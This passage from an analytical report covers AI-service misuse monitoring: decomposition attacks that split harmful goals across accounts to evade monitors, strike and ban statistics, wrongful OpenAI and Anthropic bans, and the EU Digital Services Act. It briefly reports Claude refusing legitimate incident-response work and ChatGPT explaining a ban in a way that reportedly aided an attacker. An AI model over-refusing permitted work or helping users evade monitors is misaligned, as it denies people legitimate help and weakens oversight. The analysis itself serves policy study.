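The data contained 3.62 million requests, including pieces of 8,681 harmful goals and 250,625 ordinary tasks. The researchers trained TwinGate on about 80% of the goals and tested it on goals left out of training. It caught over 76% of the harmful goals and blocked fewer than 0.2% of ordinary requests. Two filters without memory caught far fewer at a similar false-alarm rate.

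A third comparison monitor, which read a fixed window of past requests, had a fairly competitive detection rate but blocked more than 10% of ordinary requests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to this monitor, which was designed to follow one user but was tested on a stream of requests from many unidentified people.

Sun and colleagues counted a goal as caught if TwinGate blocked at least one piece of it. In one test, the first block came on average at about the third piece, after the misuser had received one or two answers. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much those answers reveal.

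At a false-alarm rate of 0.2% per request, an innocent user who sends 50 requests a day, or 1,500 a month, would get about three wrongful blocks a month. A service that counted every block as a strike could therefore give that user three strikes a month.

A TwinGate block would be a poor basis for a strike even if such blocks were rarer. The system compares each request with earlier requests from all users, so it may block someone for asking a question related to a stranger's. The person loses only one answer if the request is refused, but a strike would hold them responsible for what the stranger asked.

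Storage is also a constraint. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory could hold about 6 million past requests, or 100 minutes of traffic at the storage test's rate of 1,000 requests a second. Merging similar entries let TwinGate work almost as well with a quarter of the storage, but accuracy dropped noticeably when storage was cut to 15%. The database needs only embeddings and decisions, which is better for privacy than storing text but gives a reviewer little to examine.

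A few months later, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, found that when a service cannot link the accounts involved, no monitor they tested could both protect against such misuse and keep wrongful blocks tolerable for ordinary users. Better content monitoring therefore cannot replace linking accounts or making new ones expensive.

### Flagging misuse at the right moment

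Timing is difficult even within one session, where the service knows which requests belong together. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. The best monitors reached an AUC of 0.95 on harmful tasks made up of harmless-looking requests. This is well above the figures in the 2025 benchmark, though the test material was different.

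The researchers then checked when each monitor raised its first flag. A flag counted only if it came after the agent had first committed to something harmful and before it had carried out the overall goal. By this stricter standard, every monitor did poorly on these tasks.

A late flag doesn't prevent the harm, but it can still justify a strike or a ban. If a monitor flags a misuser before anything harmful has happened, it may be reacting only to the subject of the conversation. In that case, it would also flag honest people who work on that subject every time they use the service.

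### When three flags are better than one

Waiting for several strikes before a ban is supposed to make up for an unreliable monitor. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 1,000,000 users are misusers, and that in each session a monitor flags 90% of the misusers and 1% of everybody else. After one session each, the monitor will have flagged 900 misusers and 9,990 innocent users, so banning users after one flag would be wrong 11 times out of 12.

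Now suppose the service bans only people whom the monitor flags in all three sessions. If the monitor's errors are independent from one session to the next, the chance of three flags is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 for a misuser and 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million, for an innocent user. The service would then ban 729 misusers and about one innocent user.

But the errors may not be independent. The monitor would have the same 1% error rate if it flagged 2% of innocent users, such as security researchers, half the time and never flagged the other 98%. Each of the 19,980 people in the first group would then have a 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 chance of being flagged three times. The service would wrongly ban about 2,500 of them, more than three for every misuser.

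Both versions have the same false-alarm rate per session, so a company that measured only that rate couldn't tell which one it had.

Real strike systems ban people who collect three strikes before the strikes expire, which could take dozens of sessions. They don't usually require a flag in every session, so the table also includes a ban for anyone flagged in at least three of 30 sessions.

| Rule for a ban | Errors | Misusers banned | Innocent users banned | Share of bans that are correct |
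|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flag in one session | Either kind | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Three flags in three sessions | Independent | 729 | 1 | Over 99% |
| Three flags in three sessions | Concentrated | 729 | About 2,500 | 23% |
| Three flags in 30 sessions | Independent | Nearly all 1,000 | About 3,300 | 23% |
| Three flags in 30 sessions | Concentrated | Nearly all 1,000 | Nearly all 19,980 | 5% |

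Even if errors are independent, they add up over 30 sessions, and the service wrongly bans about 3,300 people. Strikes that expire sooner would reduce that number. If the errors are concentrated, nearly every security researcher in the example loses their account, and a smaller share of the bans is correct than after a single flag.

Repeated flags therefore make a ban trustworthy only when the monitor's errors are not concentrated in the same people. For AI services they probably are to some degree, because people tend to use a model for the same work week after week, as the hospital's security tester would.

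A different kind of evidence, such as a reviewer's reading of the conversations or the verification that trusted access requires, would add more than another flag. A second automated monitor helps only if it tends to make mistakes about different people than the first one does. A service can test whether a monitor keeps wrongly flagging the same people by having reviewers check a random sample of flagged accounts and tracking the ones they clear. If the monitor continues to flag those accounts far more often than average, its errors are concentrated, and further flags of the same kind should not count as new strikes.

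## Wrongful bans, appeals and the European rule on repeat offenders

Some people who lose their accounts have done nothing wrong. OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had suspended accounts by mistake, and in November it reportedly apologized to a security researcher it had banned for cyber abuse. Anthropic reversed about 42,000 bans in the first half of the year. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives many people who lose an account on a social platform a right to reasons and an appeal, but those rules probably don't cover most chatbot use.

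### Mistaken suspensions on 5 June 2026

On 5 June 2026, people began having trouble logging in to OpenAI's services, including Codex. OpenAI began investigating and, just under two hours later, confirmed on its status page that an issue had "caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended". It did not say what the issue was or how many accounts it had affected.

Undoing the mistake took much longer than finding it. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a timestamped copy of the status updates, shows that OpenAI declared all services recovered at 16:09 UTC. Five hours later it was still finding more affected users and was repairing subscriptions and credits. It closed the incident the next morning, almost 17 hours after it began.

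*Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a post by Madbaron on OpenAI's developer forum, claims that appealing early made things worse. Madbaron appealed at once and got a refusal that looked automatic. According to the post, OpenAI then restored the accounts of people who had not appealed but would not reopen appeals it had already refused. An OpenAI staff member replied that the company had banned Madbaron's account a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed the case by hand. Madbaron had guessed that the ban came on a Thursday, and the mass suspension was on Friday 5 June, so the staff member may well be right.

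But the staff member also confirmed that once OpenAI has issued a final appeal decision, its support staff can't reverse it or start a second review. Someone suspended because of the June error could therefore stay suspended if their appeal failed before OpenAI found the cause. When a company discovers a faulty batch of suspensions, it should reopen every appeal it refused from that batch.

### A researcher banned over a television

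On 23 October, a security researcher who posts as log4j reported that OpenAI had closed their account for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had used OpenAI's services to analyze the software in their own Samsung television and had published the analysis two days earlier. The closure cost them about $500 in credit, according to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researcher denied ever using OpenAI to look for malicious vulnerabilities or write exploits.

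On 3 November, 11 days after reporting the ban, the researcher posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologized, saying it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account and had now restored it. The screenshot is the only public evidence of the email. The email did not explain what had gone wrong or mention reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by examining it).

The evidence that the ban was part of a wider problem is firmer. *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) quotes Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, who wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and came from difficult decision boundaries. Gogineni added that OpenAI does not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. People who take devices apart tend to do it often, so false flags are likely to concentrate on them, which makes repeated strikes misleading as evidence of misuse.

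Other users said they were warned or restricted after asking Codex to reverse engineer hardware or their own code. Koebler reports that some people who do this work are now moving away from the big companies' models. A company that wrongly bans them loses honest customers and can no longer monitor the few who are dishonest.

Mistaken refusals can have the same effect. After a break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, its investigators tried Claude, which refused many of their requests because logs of an attack look much like an attack. They switched to a downloadable model that they ran on their own machines, 新智元 reports.

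### The closures of November 2026

The closures that users reported from 7 November are harder to judge. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) calls the reports unverified. Most of the users it mentions said they had received no email, and some had lost years of saved chats.

凤凰网's *ChatGPT突现账号停用风波 含200美元Pro用户在内多人被封* (2026), another Chinese news report, describes two of the complaints in more detail. One came from a subscriber to the $200-a-month plan who had joined OpenAI's cybersecurity access programme and protected the account with a physical security key. This user suspected the ban was caused by a VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from another country. Another subscriber said OpenAI had closed their account because it was linked to one the company had closed earlier. They denied ever having a second account,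 and said OpenAI rejected their appeal in about an hour.

OpenAI confirmed almost none of this. Its support staff told the VPN user that they could not discuss an individual account on a public forum, and referred the user to the appeal form. 每经网's *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026) noted that OpenAI had published neither an announcement nor a total number of bans.

The users' reports don't show a wave of mistaken bans. According to 机器之心, the accounts users mentioned most often included ones whose owners had resold free API credit, shared a subscription or bought one at the lower price charged in another country. Many of those owners had probably broken OpenAI's terms. But someone with only one account can't easily disprove a link to another without knowing what the link is, and it might be a second-hand laptop or a relative's payment card.

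### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals for bans and appeals. In the table, the figures for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025) and those for early 2026 from Anthropic (2026). The last three columns are calculated from the others.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
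| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Anthropic's overturn rate, the share of appeals that end with the sanction reversed, rose from about 3% in 2025 to 10.6% in early 2026. The rate covers only sanctions that were appealed, so it does not show that one in ten of Anthropic's bans is a mistake or that its bans have become three times less accurate.

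The overturn rate covers only people who appeal, and they are not a random sample of those banned. Suppose two services each ban 100,000 people, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The first wrongly bans 1,000 people. Half of them appeal, along with 500 people who deserved the ban, so its overturn rate is 50%. The second wrongly bans 20,000 people but does not email the people it bans, so only 500 of the 20,000 find the appeal form and use it, along with 4,500 people who deserved the ban. Its overturn rate is 10%, although it wrongly bans twenty times as many people.

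Real reviewers also get some appeals wrong, and they may restore an account out of leniency. If every reversal was correct, about 3.7 in every 1,000 bans in early 2026 were mistakes that Anthropic has corrected. That is roughly the minimum rate of wrongful bans, and the figures don't provide a maximum.

Anthropic could estimate its error rate by fully reviewing a random sample of bans, including ones that nobody appealed. If it checked 1,000 bans and found 30 mistakes, the estimate would be 3%, give or take about one percentage point. At that hypothetical rate, about 340,000 of the 11.4 million bans in early 2026 would have been mistakes, eight times the number of accounts Anthropic restored.

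The mix of bans may also have changed. In the notes to its figures for early 2025, Anthropic (2025) listed only usage policy violations as grounds for a ban. In the notes to the next set, Anthropic (2026) added violations of its consumer and commercial terms and of its supported regions policy. Either the later totals include more kinds of ban, or Anthropic described the same kinds more fully.

A ban for connecting from an unsupported country is much easier to overturn than one that depends on what a conversation meant, because the user may have been on holiday and may be able to prove it. If bans for location became more common in 2026, the overturn rate could have risen even if Anthropic's detectors for harmful use were as accurate as before. It could also have risen because reviewers became more lenient, or because Anthropic banned people more carelessly.

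For the same reason, the total of 11.4 million bans does not measure how many attempts there were to do harm. A reseller who opens 20,000 accounts for customers in an unsupported country can add 20,000 to the total, even if every customer only wants help with homework, and a fraudster who opens ten accounts with a stolen card adds ten. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how many of these accounts were used to ask Claude for something dangerous, or how many belonged to people the company had banned before.

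### Standards for a fair procedure

Many of the complaints against OpenAI are about procedure, such as a missing email, an unexplained link or a very quick refusal. The Santa Clara Principles are among the best-known standards for how an online service should handle such cases. A group of civil society organizations and academics published them in 2018 and expanded them in 2021, mainly with social platforms in mind.

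Under these principles, a company that suspends an account should notify the user, identify the content and the specific rule, and explain how it detected the violation. The user should still be able to read the notice after losing the account. On appeal, someone who was not involved in the original decision should review the case, consider any new information from the user and explain the result. Companies may make exceptions to the notice requirement, such as for spam or malware, if their rules state them clearly.

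Companies should also publish their numbers, including how many accounts they restored on their own initiative after finding a mistake. OpenAI did not give that number in June.

A fair penalty must also be proportionate, meaning no heavier than the violation warrants. This requirement is the closest to the idea of graduated sanctions. Whether a chatbot ban is proportionate depends partly on what the user loses besides access to the model. The researcher lost money, and some of the people who complained in November lost notes and diaries.

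### Whether explanations reduce repeat violations

Fair treatment matters even if it has no effect on behaviour. There is some evidence that it also reduces repeat violations, though most of that evidence comes from social platforms and concerns relatively minor offences.

*Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where only some moderators explain why they remove a post. Users who got an explanation were less likely to have another post removed later. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over ones from bots, which suggests that an automated notice may be enough if it is specific. However, moderators chose when to explain, and they may have done so more often for users who seemed willing to learn.

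Many people whose posts are removed need an explanation. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (2019), Jhaver, Appling and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after a moderator had removed one of their posts. More than a third did not understand why it was removed. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

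Tyler, Katsaros and colleagues found in *Social Media Governance* (2021) that Facebook users who thought the platform had handled their violation fairly were less likely to break the rules again. This is a correlation, as with the Wikipedia editors who complained of unfair blocks. People who accept a platform's rules may be more likely both to judge its procedure fair and to follow them.

The randomized experiments give stronger evidence, but on a slightly different question, because they tested messages shown before people posted rather than explanations of a penalty. In *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms in 2,190 online science discussions*, Matias (2019) displayed the rules at the top of randomly chosen discussions in Reddit's science forum. Newcomers' compliance rose by more than 8 percentage points. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang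 and Fratamico (2022) tested a prompt that asked Twitter users to reconsider an offensive tweet. Users eligible for the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group.

Clear explanations therefore probably prevent some repeat violations, but none of these studies tested them on people who knew the rule and intended to break it.

### What a misuser gains from a fair procedure

Companies have serious objections to these demands. Detailed reasons for a ban can teach people how to avoid detection, as ChatGPT reportedly did when it explained the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first ban to her. Some risks are also so severe that a company has to act before warning users or hearing from them. Both objections are correct in some cases, but they are stronger against some parts of a fair procedure than others.

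Providers have little reason to close an account without telling the user. A misuser will find out at the next login anyway, while an honest user who gets no email may take the closure for a technical fault and never appeal. A warning before the ban, however, would give a fast-moving distillation network, or someone who wants help spreading a pathogen, more time to succeed.

The risk of telling a banned user the reason for the ban depends on how detailed the reason is. Naming the rule tells a misuser little. Identifying the conversation helps an honest user much more, and would have let the researcher explain that the device was their own television. But a misuser who sent 100 disguised requests and learns which one led to the ban can draw conclusions about the other 99. Describing exactly what the detector responded to helps a misuser most and usually adds the least for an honest user.

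For ordinary violations, a sensible service would tell the user which rule and which conversation led to the sanction. Where a single successful misuse could be catastrophic, it would name only the rule. Users in those severe cases can't answer evidence they haven't seen, so careful human review matters more. When only two accounts are linked, the service could say whether the accounts share a card or a device and let the user explain the link. It has no reason to do this for each of the 20,000 accounts in a network.

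The need to act quickly is also a poor argument for a disproportionate penalty. A service that suspects an attack can lock the account immediately and decide on a ban after someone reviews the case. Safety doesn't normally require the service to withhold a user's diary or confiscate unused credit. Confiscating credit makes it more expensive to start again, which matters against networks, but it costs a wrongly banned person just as much, so the service could hold the money until the appeal is over.

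The main objection to human review is its cost, since it gives misusers no information. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and a reviewer works 1,000 hours in half a year. Anthropic would have needed about 1,900 reviewers to check every ban in early 2026, but only about 66 to check every appeal. A company of its size can afford 66 reviewers. Checking every ban would be expensive and often pointless, for example when one reseller has opened thousands of identical accounts. A person may still have reviewed an appeal that was refused within an hour, since the review could have taken only ten minutes.

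Even a severe risk is no reason to refuse an appeal, because the account can stay closed until the decision. A network of misusers could flood the system with appeals or use them to find out which excuses work, and a limit of one appeal per ban would reduce both problems. But the limit needs an exception for new evidence, including the company's own discovery that it made a mistake. Otherwise, innocent people who appeal promptly would be unable to use evidence found later.

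Banned users should not have to rely on publicity in place of an appeal. OpenAI restored the researcher's account after a public argument that drew in Eric S. Raymond, a well-known figure in open-source software. It is unclear whether the ordinary appeal would have succeeded without the attention, and most banned users could not attract similar attention.

### Article 23 of the Digital Services Act

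The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, turns several of these demands into legal duties. Under Article 23, an online platform must first warn users who frequently provide manifestly illegal content, then suspend them for a reasonable period. It must likewise warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded reports or complaints before it stops processing them.

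The article therefore requires platforms to punish repeat offenders and limits how they do it. It does not define "frequently" or "reasonable". According to the law's preamble, content is manifestly illegal if a layperson could tell, without any substantive analysis, that it is illegal.

Before suspending anyone, the platform must assess the case individually, weighing at least the number of violations in a given period, their share of everything the user posted, their seriousness and consequences, and the user's intention if the platform can identify it.

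Suppose two sellers each list five obviously counterfeit watches in a month. The first has ten listings in total and the second has 5,000. A simple strike counter would treat them the same, just as YouTube can end a channel after three strikes in 90 days, however many videos it has uploaded. Under Article 23, the platform must consider the share of each seller's listings that were illegal, which is half for the first and one in a thousand for the second. If the five items were stolen passports, the offence might be serious enough to justify suspending both sellers.

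The share of an account's requests that are violations would be a worse guide for an AI service, because only a tiny proportion of the requests from an account in a reseller's network may look suspicious. The gravity of a violation is more useful.

Platforms must also use their terms of service to explain their policy on repeat offenders, with examples of what they take into account and how they decide the length of a suspension. If this duty applied to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's rules would probably be too vague, because they specify neither a number of strikes nor a standard suspension.

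Article 23 does not rule out permanent bans. Under the preamble, platforms may set stricter measures, instead of responding gradually, for manifestly illegal content connected with serious crimes such as child sexual abuse. They may also act against other violations of their own terms.

### Reasons, complaints and outside settlement

Three other articles cover what happens after a service imposes a penalty. They apply to different kinds of service, which matters for chatbots.

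| Article | Who must comply | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information that users provide | A specific statement of reasons, including the facts, the rule, any use of automation and the ways to contest the decision |
| 20 | Online platforms, except small companies | A free complaint procedure, open for at least six months, with decisions that are not solely automated |
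| 21 | Online platforms, except small companies | Access to a certified outside body that can review the dispute |
| 23 | Online platforms, except small companies | A warning before suspension for frequent, manifestly illegal content |

The service must give the user the statement of reasons by the time the penalty takes effect, if it has their contact details. The statement must be as precise as reasonably possible in the circumstances, which may leave the service some room to protect its detection methods. The requirement doesn't apply to deceptive commercial content in high volumes, so a service need not write to every account in a spam network.

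Under Article 21, the user can choose any certified body that handles that kind of dispute. If the body decides for the user, the platform pays the body's fees. A user who loses normally does not have to pay the platform's costs. But the decision isn't binding, so the platform can still refuse to restore the account, and the user may have to go to court.

If these rules covered an ordinary ChatGPT ban, Madbaron could ask somebody outside the company to review OpenAI's final refusal. The user whose appeal failed in an hour would have a right to a decision that was not made solely by automation.

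### Which parts of a chatbot the law reaches

The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores what its users provide and disseminates it to the public at their request. Private conversations with Claude or ChatGPT are not normally disseminated to the public, so Articles 20, 21 and 23 probably do not apply to them. Features that let people publish something, such as OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT, are more likely to qualify, unless they are a minor and purely ancillary part of the service. Article 17 requires only hosting, which might include saving conversations, but this is less settled.

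Anthropic accepts that the Digital Services Act covers part of Claude.ai. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and excludes everything the company considers out of scope, but the overview doesn't list which features are in scope. Web search presumably is, because the overview describes blocking web addresses that lead to illegal or prohibited material, partly through an outside search provider. The overview also describes taking action against accounts. A European user who loses a Claude account can't tell from it whether the Act covers the conversation that caused the ban.

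The European Commission classified ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT must meet the additional duties by January 2027.

There had been some doubt about whether a chatbot that composes an answer is a search engine. *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, had argued in February that the legal test should be what the service does for its users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point to the legal definition, under which a search engine lets people search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT has been able to do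 that since it gained access to the web.

The designation concerns the search function, which has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, it requires the provider to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, give access to data and publish transparency reports. A search engine is not automatically a hosting service or an online platform, so the designation does not by itself give users a right to reasons, an appeal or the warning in Article 23.

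It could still help banned users indirectly. Article 14, which also covers search engines, requires a service to enforce its terms proportionately and with regard for fundamental rights. The largest services must also assess risks to those rights, including risks from how they enforce their terms. An auditor could therefore ask OpenAI how often it wrongly bans people who use the search function. Reviewing a random sample of bans would measure this far better than an overturn rate.

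Roblox received its designation the same day, as a very large online *platform* with 46.6 million EU users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Article 23 does apply to Roblox, but it covers only users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Much of the bullying and scamming in Roblox's suspension experiments may have broken only the company's own rules. Roblox can largely design its own graduated sanctions for those violations, though it must still give European users reasons and an appeal.

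A researcher in the EU who lost a ChatGPT account over a private analysis of a television would be in a weaker position. They might get a statement of reasons if a court accepted that saving conversations makes ChatGPT a hosting service. To claim a review by qualified staff under Article 20, they would also have to show that the ban concerned a part of ChatGPT that publishes users' content.
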